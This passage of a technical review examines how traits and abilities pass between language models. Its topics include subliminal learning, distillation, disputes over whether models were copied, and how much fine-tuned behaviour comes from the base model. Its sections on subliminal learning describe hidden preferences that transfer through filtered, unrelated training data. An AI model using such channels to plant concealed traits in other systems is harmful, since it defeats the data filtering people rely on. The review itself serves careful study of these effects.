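Tang and colleagues discovered that the public Pythia variants labelled as having different initial weights actually had the same ones, so the researchers had to train two new models for the experiment. Anyone who had relied on the labels would have treated models with shared initial weights as independent.

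Part of the transfer between models may come from how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues generated lists by drawing each number at random with the biased teacher's frequencies, so the order had no pattern. Training on these lists preserved 40 to 92% of the same-model effect in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal seems to take different forms in different models.

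Larger models show a similar gap between related and unrelated pairs. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students trained on the same million number lists from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher that preferred cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers and the Llama-3.1-8B student in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run, although smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

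Abilities can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher had learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A student from the same base model, trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, improved from about 27% to 59.8% in the most successful setting. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

Hidden traits seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. According to Tang and colleagues, preferences passed between families through natural-language text in earlier experiments, even after the text was filtered. R1 and Qwen were pretrained separately, so the number experiments suggest that R1's hidden traits would pass only weakly into its Qwen students. That prediction is less certain because the students were trained on long passages of R1's prose.

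### When subliminal learning fails

A shared base doesn't guarantee transfer either. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Mistral's Ministral-8B and a weaker effect in Google's Gemma than in Qwen. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal, including those trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers.

The result also depends on details of the training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the rank of the student's adapter. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, Qwen students of a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, and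 in 12.9% without a system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of adapters. Blank and colleagues likewise found no subliminal transfer with full fine-tuning. They also found none with plain gradient descent, even though the theoretical explanation for the effect assumes this method. Tang and colleagues, however, obtained transfer in Pythia-160M by combining full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, using a much higher learning rate than the usual optimiser needs. Adapters are therefore not necessary, though the effect may be hard to produce without them in larger models.

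### Same-origin and cross-origin teachers

Many developers now use on-policy distillation, in which the student generates text, the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token, and the student shifts its probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student much more information than sampled text does, and it can weaken the advantage of sharing a base with the teacher. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, a teacher made from a different model passed on more of the preference than one made from the student's own base.

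Much of this transfer isn't hidden, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation, transfer within one model fell sharply but did not disappear. Between two sizes of Pythia, almost no transfer from the smaller model to the larger remained.

Common ancestry made more difference for reasoning. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) call a teacher and student same-origin if they derive from the same base model, and cross-origin otherwise. Several of their students were R1 distillations. For the 7B student, they compared Polaris-7B, a same-origin teacher, with Light-R1-14B, a cross-origin teacher that scores clearly higher on mathematics. The student trained with Polaris-7B performed better. After training only on English problems, it also came close to its teacher on Chinese problems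 and on longer problems made of several linked questions. The student trained with Light-R1-14B gained almost nothing on the longer problems.

The same pattern appeared across subjects. Students trained on mathematics prompts with a same-origin teacher came close to the teacher's level in programming, almost as close as if they had trained on programming prompts. When the teacher had a different origin, students trained on mathematics prompts were much worse at programming than those trained on programming prompts. Weaknesses also transferred. One same-origin teacher was worse at science than its student, and distillation from it lowered the student's science score whether the prompts were about mathematics or science.

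Li and colleagues suggest that a common origin makes the teacher's probabilities more compatible with the student's. Their main comparisons do not isolate origin, though, because the cross-origin teachers were also larger than the students. In one of these pairs, Polaris-7B taught the 1.5B R1 distillation. Polaris-7B descends from the 7B R1 distillation, so both models had learned from R1, but they had different Qwen bases. Polaris-7B was less effective than a 1.5B teacher from the student's own base, so learning from the same teacher did not make up for the lack of common weights.

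These results are compatible with those of Tang and colleagues. A preference for one animal is a small change that can show directly in a teacher's probabilities. Reasoning involves many connected behaviors, and a student that shares its teacher's base model may be able to learn them together.

### Allegations of unauthorized distillation

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using outputs to train competing models. Jang and colleagues cite reports from both companies that others have tried to collect outputs for that purpose. OpenAI reported this in a letter to a US House committee dated 12 February 2026, and Anthropic in a post about "distillation attacks" on 23 February.

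Evidence that somebody collected a model's answers does not show which released model, if any, they trained on them. A method like SCOUT could help identify that model, but Jang and colleagues warn against treating a match as conclusive and recommend weighing it alongside independent evidence. A developer may also have trained on a public dataset of another model's answers, or on the answers of an intermediate student model, without querying the original service.

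## Disputes over parentage and the evidence used in them

Since 2024, outsiders have publicly challenged the stated origin of several well-known models. Three of the four main cases below ended within days because someone apologised or confirmed the claim. The fourth, over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, remains unresolved. No formal weight test settled any of these cases, although one could have helped in most.

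### Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5

On 29 May 2024, Siddharth Sharma, Aksh Garg and Mustafa Aljadery announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images as well as text. They claimed it could be trained for less than $500 and performed about as well as GPT-4V, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3, according to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*. A GitHub user called pzc163 then posted a long list of similarities between Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from the startup ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University.

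The first evidence came from public files. Java Tech Enthusiast's *Did Stanford’s Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?* describes the two projects' source and configuration files as almost identical, and Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024) adds that the projects had almost identical errors. Shared errors are stronger evidence than shared working code, because two teams may have good reasons to write the same function but are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Even shared errors show only that somebody copied code. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reports that Sharma and Garg at first conceded only that "our architecture is very similar".

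An unusual ability gave better evidence about the model itself. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 could recognise the ancient script of the Tsinghua Bamboo Strips, a collection of texts from China's Warring States period that researchers had scanned and annotated. The MiniCPM team confirmed that Llama3-V could too, according to Landian News' *Stanford Undergrads Apologize Amid Accusations of AI Research Plagiarism*. A team training its own model would have needed similar annotated images, which are rare. Llama3-V could also have gained the ability by training on MiniCPM's answers, but only if somebody had asked MiniCPM about this script.

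*Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) treats the case as an example of a more general method, though it describes the characters as oracle bone inscriptions. In this method, a developer tests a suspect model on rare question-and-answer pairs from the developer's own training data. Outsiders can seldom run such a test because they don't know what the data contain.

Sharma and Garg apologised on 3 June, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that they said Aljadery had written the code and had not responded when they asked him for the training code and proof of originality. They also said that they had mainly helped to promote the model and had now removed it, according to Pandaily's *Stanford AI Project Authors Apologize for Plagiarizing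 Chinese Large Model*. The apology ended the dispute, but it came from two people who, by their own account, had not written the code, and it does not establish exactly which weights Llama3-V took from MiniCPM.

Comparing the two models' weights directly could have misled investigators because both models, as their names indicate, used Meta's Llama 3. Their language weights would have been similar even if neither team had copied the other. Investigators could have run a useful test by subtracting Llama 3's weights from each model's and comparing the resulting task vectors, which are usually almost unrelated in independent fine-tunes of the same base. They could also have compared the parts that connect the image encoder to the language model, since those do not come from Llama 3.

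### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. The group claimed that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, meaning it had converted Qwen's weights into a mixture of experts and continued training.

The main evidence offered was the correlation between the standard-deviation curves of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B across layers. It was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the key matrices, 0.939 for the value matrices and 0.973 for the output matrices, averaging 0.927, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for most other pairs of models. The two models' feed-forward curves also looked alike, while those of Qwen2.5-14B and another Qwen model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, clearly differed.

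Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. Using open-source code could explain similarities in the models' code but not copied weights.

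The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy still available. Its removal is not evidence for either side. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis. That claim seems too strong, because Huawei had published the weights and the method needs little more than the standard deviation of each matrix.

Pangu's correlation of 0.927 is hard to interpret. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) applies the same statistic to ten pairs of closely related models, most of them Qwen models and their fine-tunes, and reports scores between 0.997 and 1.000. Pangu's lower score doesn't clear Huawei, because upcycling and very long training could have reduced it. The score falls between those of ordinary fine-tunes and those of the most similar pairs within the Qwen brand, which reached 0.9 in HonestAGI's own data.

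High scores can also have causes other than copied weights. *Who Built This Model?* finds that the statistic partly saturates for models in the same series because they share an architecture and a training process. If Huawei closely followed Qwen's published design, that might explain some of the similarity.

Yoon and colleagues also argue that the fingerprint is very robust because it survived Pangu's training, which they put at 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another. This reasoning is circular because it assumes that Pangu descends from Qwen. Their best independent evidence of robustness is the openly upcycled Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, whose curves still resemble its parent's.

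Pangu and Qwen have different tokenizers. Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei gave new random vectors to the tokens that did not match. Zhang's experiments suggest that such a change would not hide a shared origin for long. Zhang's test compares the vectors that two models assign to their shared tokens and finds the rotation that best maps one set onto the other. If the models share an origin, this rotation is close to a reordering of the vectors' entries, and a score called the trace is high.

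Zhang tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose token vectors have 896 entries, by discarding the vectors and training the model further with another tokenizer. For a model of this width, a trace above about 102 is significant, even after allowing for every possible reordering. The trace was 94.5 after 1.64 billion tokens, below this threshold, and 179.6 after 3.28 billion. After 4.82 billion tokens, the test matched all 896 entries correctly.

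The same test found no significant match between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have very similar architectures, so borrowing a design should not by itself produce a significant match. The test linked Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B to its parent with a p-value of 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹. This kind of test would be much better evidence about Pangu than the correlation of 0.927. Zhang included Pangu in a comparison of 25 models but listed it as "unclear origin", separately from the known derivatives and the independently developed models. The claim that Huawei copied Qwen remains unproven.

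### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

In January 2026, the South Korean company Upstage was one of five teams in a government project to develop AI models independently. The rules required each team to train its model from scratch, and the government planned to eliminate one team after an evaluation that month. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

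Ko's main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' normalization vectors, KoreaTechDesk reports. Upstage was also accused of copying source code and manipulating the licence. According to Digital Today, its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied that the company had reused parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase under the Apache 2.0 licence to make Solar easier to run, and had since corrected the licence notice.

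Upstage held a public session in Seoul on 2 January and streamed it on YouTube. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the company disclosed the model's entire training record. Kim also argued, correctly, that the cosine between normalization vectors would be high for any two models. Ko apologised the next day and said he had published the claim before verifying it further because the model was being discussed nationally.

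Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* then corrected the original analysis by subtracting each vector's mean before comparing the vectors. It added two controls: INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent model from Microsoft. For each pair, the table gives the results for the layer with the highest ordinary cosine.

| Pair | Ordinary cosine | After subtracting the means |
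| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the original measure, Solar Open would also have looked like a derivative of Phi. Comparing different layers showed the same problem. If Solar descended from GLM, its tenth layer should resemble GLM's tenth layer more than GLM's thirtieth, but the average ordinary cosine between the two models was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for layers in different positions.

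The corrected figures remove Ko's evidence but do not prove that Solar is independent. Sionic AI notes that the normalization vectors make up less than 0.0002% of a model with 100 billion parameters. The fine-tuning that produced INTELLECT-3 changed fewer than a tenth of these vectors' entries in most layers, so a correlation near 1 is unsurprising. Much longer training might have changed the vectors more. A developer could also replace the vectors and keep the large matrices.

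The training record is better evidence of independence, because the loss early in training can show whether a model started from random weights. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, its training loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) starts near ln 150,000, or about 11.9. A copied model would normally start much lower. If the developer had also replaced its token vectors, the loss might start high, but it should then fall unusually fast.

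A developer could falsify a training log, so checkpoints saved early in training would be more convincing evidence. Outsiders could test whether the checkpoints lead to the released model and whether any of them resemble the alleged parent.

Upstage and Zhipu had both published their weights, so anyone could also have compared the large matrices directly. Zhang did this for an older Upstage model, SOLAR-10.7B, which Upstage openly built from Mistral 7B, and found that its 48 layers came from Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. If Upstage had built Solar Open from GLM in a similar way, a comparison might have revealed a similar pattern.

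### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Composer 2 is a programming model from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Cursor launched the model in March 2026 without mentioning that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026), a user on X then found references to Kimi while experimenting with Cursor's connection settings.

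Cursor confirmed that it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest came from Cursor's own training. By that account, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used for Kimi K2.5.

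This ratio does not measure how much of Kimi remains in Composer 2. Reinforcement learning, for example, can use much of its compute to generate answers, so training with a lot of compute does not necessarily change the weights much. Measuring the change would require Composer 2's weights, but Cursor provides the model only as a service. Without Cursor's confirmation, outsiders would have had to rely on the references to Kimi and on tests of Composer's outputs.

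Cursor also built the next version, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* names the base when describing the model. The complaint about Composer 2 concerned disclosure, since nobody disputed its parentage once Cursor had confirmed it. Whether Cursor had to credit Moonshot depends on Kimi's licence and any agreement between the companies.

### Which evidence could settle each case

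| Evidence | Cases | What it can show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source code and configuration files | Llama3-V, Solar Open | Copied code or design | Models can share code without sharing weights |
| Rare ability | Llama3-V | Access to unusual data or to the other model | Outsiders rarely know what to test |
| Weight statistics | Pangu Pro MoE, Solar Open | Shared origin of the weights | Misleading without unrelated pairs for comparison |
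| Training records and checkpoints | Solar Open | Training from random weights | The developer controls them |
| Another model's name in a service | Composer 2 | A possible base model | The label may be wrong or out of date |
| Admission | Llama3-V, Composer 2 | Parentage, and often the order of descent | The person may not know the full history |

A shared tokenizer would add little evidence of shared parentage. Developers often reuse open tokenizers for models they train from scratch, and Zhang's experiment shows that a developer can also replace the tokenizer of a copied model.

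Solar Open and Pangu Pro MoE were the best candidates for a weight test, because anyone could download them and the central question was whether their developers had trained them from scratch. A test of Llama3-V would have needed to account for the Llama 3 weights it shared with the model it was accused of copying. Outsiders could not run a weight test on Composer 2.

Weight comparisons did help in the case of Reflection-70B, which its developer marketed in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, users compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up. The developer had always presented Reflection as a derivative, so users were checking the developer's account of the fine-tuning.

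A proven match would have had different consequences in each case. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows derivatives as long as developers keep the required notices. If Huawei had used it, the main issues would have been attribution and the truth of Huawei's denial. For Upstage, even a licensed copy of GLM would have broken the project's rule that teams train from scratch. The Llama3-V team could have built openly on MiniCPM, subject to its licence, but they had presented the model as their own work.

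## Behaviour that survives fine-tuning

Proving that one model descends from another does not show how much of its behaviour came from its ancestor. Even if parent and child share a trait, the child might have learned it from the fine-tuning data. A better experiment fine-tunes two base models on each of two datasets, producing four models. A trait that comes from a base should appear in both models made from that base, and a trait that comes from a dataset should appear in both models trained on that dataset.

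### Swapping instruction data between two bases

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran this experiment on 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. They measured each bias by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring, one version asks what share of a company's testing equipment to assign to a new procedure. The other version first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. The score is the difference between the answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and is positive if the model shows the usual human bias.

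The two base models were OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B. Their developers had fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The resulting models had opposite biases on some tests. On belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on both datasets, using three random seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models. To reduce the computing needed, they used LoRA adapters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

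Changing only the random seed could alter a bias considerably. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 with different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias. Averaging over seeds helped, but the averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

These are the average scores for four of the biases:

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
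| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Information bias | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Belief bias and the framing effect depended almost entirely on the base model, while loss aversion depended on the fine-tuning dataset. Information bias, the habit of seeking information that cannot affect a decision, was strong in only one combination of model and dataset.

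To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a vector and tested how well the models group by base or by dataset. One of their measures is the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the other group, then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The clustering score is near 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and near 0 when the grouping is no better than chance. It was calculated once using one score per bias and again using separate scores for each of 200 scenarios.

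| Grouping | One score per bias | Separate scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By base | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By an automatic clustering method | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping the models by base works better than grouping them by instruction data, though the silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases. The average distance was 1.24 for models with the same instruction data and 1.28 for models with different instruction data.

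Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. This is true of the overall pattern but not of every bias. In their published averages, changing the base model made a larger difference than changing the fine-tuning dataset for 18 of the 32 biases, a smaller difference for 13, and an equal difference for one. Many of these differences are within the variation between random seeds.

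The experiment also crossed only two bases with two datasets. The significance test treats each model separately, but three seeds of one combination are not independent evidence about the base. There are only three ways to divide four combinations into two pairs, so even if neither the base nor the dataset mattered, dividing by base would give the best grouping a third of the time. The same pattern appeared in six public models that other developers had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations. With no effect of base or dataset, the chance of both results would be about one in nine. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, so the experiment can't show which of these differences produced the biases.

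### Rewards unrelated to the answer

Reinforcement learning offers another way to hold the training fixed and change the base. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model generates several answers to a problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest. A common version called GRPO then compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

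Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B after replacing the correct reward with less informative ones, including a reward given at random to half the answers. Before this training, the model's accuracy was 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

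| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards. In six Llama and OLMo models, however, random and incorrect rewards almost never helped and sometimes lowered accuracy.

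Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a behaviour Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. The model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Simply making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

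The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but did better without it, and almost all of its improvement came from problems where it stopped using code. Fine-tuning can also lead a model to use code often but poorly. OLMo2-7B never wrote code, but its fine-tuned version did so in 98.0% of answers. Those answers were 21.0% accurate, compared with 40.0% for its answers in ordinary language.

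### Three explanations for the Qwen results

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so something else must have favoured the useful habit. The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a GRPO rule that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. Once the probability has moved by more than a set fraction ε, further updates in that direction no longer count.

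With random rewards, upward and downward updates cancel on average while a token's probability stays within the limits. Above the upper limit only downward updates take effect, and below the lower limit only upward ones do. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ε = 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so corrections can go in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so it can cross only the lower limit, where the correction is upward. On balance, training strengthens what the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, they did not see the same steady gain, though results varied a great deal between seeds.

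Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had already memorised test answers. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time, though it had not seen the full question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2.0% correctly. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's own technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because MATH's training and validation problems are so similar.

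Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Accuracy rose steadily with correct rewards but not with random or incorrect ones, and collapsed when they rewarded only wrong answers. They conclude that the earlier gains came from leaked test data rather than Qwen's mathematical strength.

The evidence of memorisation is strong, but the arithmetic experiment does not rule out every other explanation. Long calculations with decimal answers differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new, and Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for answers that came close. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which memorised answers alone would not explain. Contamination and clipping could both be involved, since clipping would also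 strengthen memorised answers.

Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models scored much lower with the official chat format than without it, so part of the gain may come from learning to handle the format rather than from better mathematics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outscore the same model before that training when the earlier version is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

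Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, which is that a strong model gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes and do less damage. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports their argument that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal and that random rewards can help models other than Qwen. The review treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

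*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) removes one of these differences. It compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of the main pretraining run and one after 5 billion further tokens. Both started from identical adapter weights and trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, yet the results differed. The number of mistakes that happened to earn a reward was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference, and the state of the base model must matter in some other way.

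Depending on the cause, a fine-tuned model may inherit a method of reasoning, memorised answers or both. In all three accounts, though, the effect of the same training depends on the base model. A method tested only on Qwen models may therefore fail elsewhere, and Shao and colleagues recommend testing on other families.

### Pass@k and the limits of the base

If even random rewards can bring out a skill, correct rewards might also do little more than bring out what the base already has. Researchers test this by giving the base many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

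pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Since p is unknown, researchers usually generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers chosen at random are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were given many attempts.

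For example, suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves the easy one with probability 0.5 and the hard one with probability 0.02, and training changes these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.001.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.26 | 0.997 |
| After training | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The trained model is more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but it has almost lost a solution that the base occasionally found.

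Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could already produce the reasoning paths that the trained models used. They conclude that the base limits what the trained model can do. Distillation, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns from a teacher model. By this account, a derivative trained with reinforcement learning gets its abilities from its ancestor, while a distilled one may get some of them from an unrelated model.

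At large k, pass@k is less decisive than it looks. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A base model can score well without a sound method unless researchers also check its reasoning. Similarly, 256 failures do not prove that the base model lacks an ability, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. Language models also give every possible text some probability, so whether a solution counts as "already in the base" depends on how low a probability researchers accept.

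Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment offers some evidence against a fixed limit. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better on average than the original model's best of 16 attempts. They suggest that it learned to apply its skill at single steps to longer calculations. However, the original model might have caught up if given hundreds of attempts instead of 16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not beat its best of 16 after the same training, so the gain again depended on the starting model.

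How developers choose training problems may also matter. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if every answer in the group gets the same reward. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one. Training on easier problems could teach the model intermediate skills, so that it solves the harder problem often enough to learn from it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can take a model beyond its base. The results of Yue and colleagues may therefore reflect the training methods they tested more than reinforcement learning in general.

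### Adaptation with a constant vector

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, ask a similar question about ordinary fine-tuning. They measured how adapting a model to a task changes its hidden states, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. For an input x, they split the change into two parts:

h_adapted(x) − h_base(x) = F̄ + F̃(x)

F̄ is the average change over all inputs, and F̃(x) is the part of the change specific to input x. The researchers reasoned that if fine-tuning mainly selects an ability the model already has, most of the change should be the same for every input.

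They trained LoRA adapters for 18 models on 17 question-answering and classification tasks and 9 behaviours, such as answering in a given language. On the tasks, replacing each adapter's output with its average kept 85% of the improvement, while removing the average kept 61%. These figures add up to more than 100% because some of the improvement can come from either part alone.

They next trained a "shift adapter", which adds one fixed vector at each layer whatever the input. Its average accuracy on the tasks was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the unadapted models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 40,000 trainable parameters, while the LoRA adapter has 9.2 million. Since these vectors are the same for every question, only the frozen model can distinguish one question from another.

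This is good evidence that light fine-tuning relies heavily on abilities already in the starting model. It does not prove that the model already had the expertise, because a shift adapter could also learn an arbitrary letter cipher or lookup table that the model could not have learned in pretraining. Gröger and colleagues answer that the vector stored the table, while the model already had the ability to use one. They count an ability as already present only if the fixed vector also works on inputs outside the training data.

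Most of the tasks also have short, labelled answers. An unadapted model may score poorly because it doesn't answer in the expected form, and a fixed vector might correct that without improving its knowledge. Of the 18 models, 14 were already instruction-tuned, so "base" here often means the starting model rather than a purely pretrained one. Results from the other four, three purely pretrained and one partly tuned, do not suggest that this changed the main result.

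Checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-7B show more directly that the abilities came from pretraining. Gröger and colleagues adapted 15 of them. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a shift adapter already raised accuracy on text classification from 0.57 to 0.86. On science questions and several other kinds of task, the same method did no better than always giving the most common answer until the model had seen about 105 billion tokens.

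Alibaba mixed instruction data into Qwen2.5's pretraining, while Google kept such data out of the Gemma 2 base models, according to *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026). Xu compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions, looking for a direction in their activations that separates explanations using analogies from literal ones. All seven base models had such a direction, but adding it to the activations made the Qwen base models use more analogies and had little effect on the Gemma ones. The direction also changed less between base and tuned versions in Qwen (cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97) than in Gemma (0.37 to 0.66).

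Xu attributes the difference to how much instruction data each base model was trained on. That is plausible, but the models come from only three brands, which differ in many other ways. Another limitation is that a Qwen model judged the answers, though a small study with human raters broadly supported its judgements. If Xu is right, a derivative of a Qwen base may inherit behaviour that a derivative of a Gemma base would have to acquire in fine-tuning.

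### Inherited weaknesses

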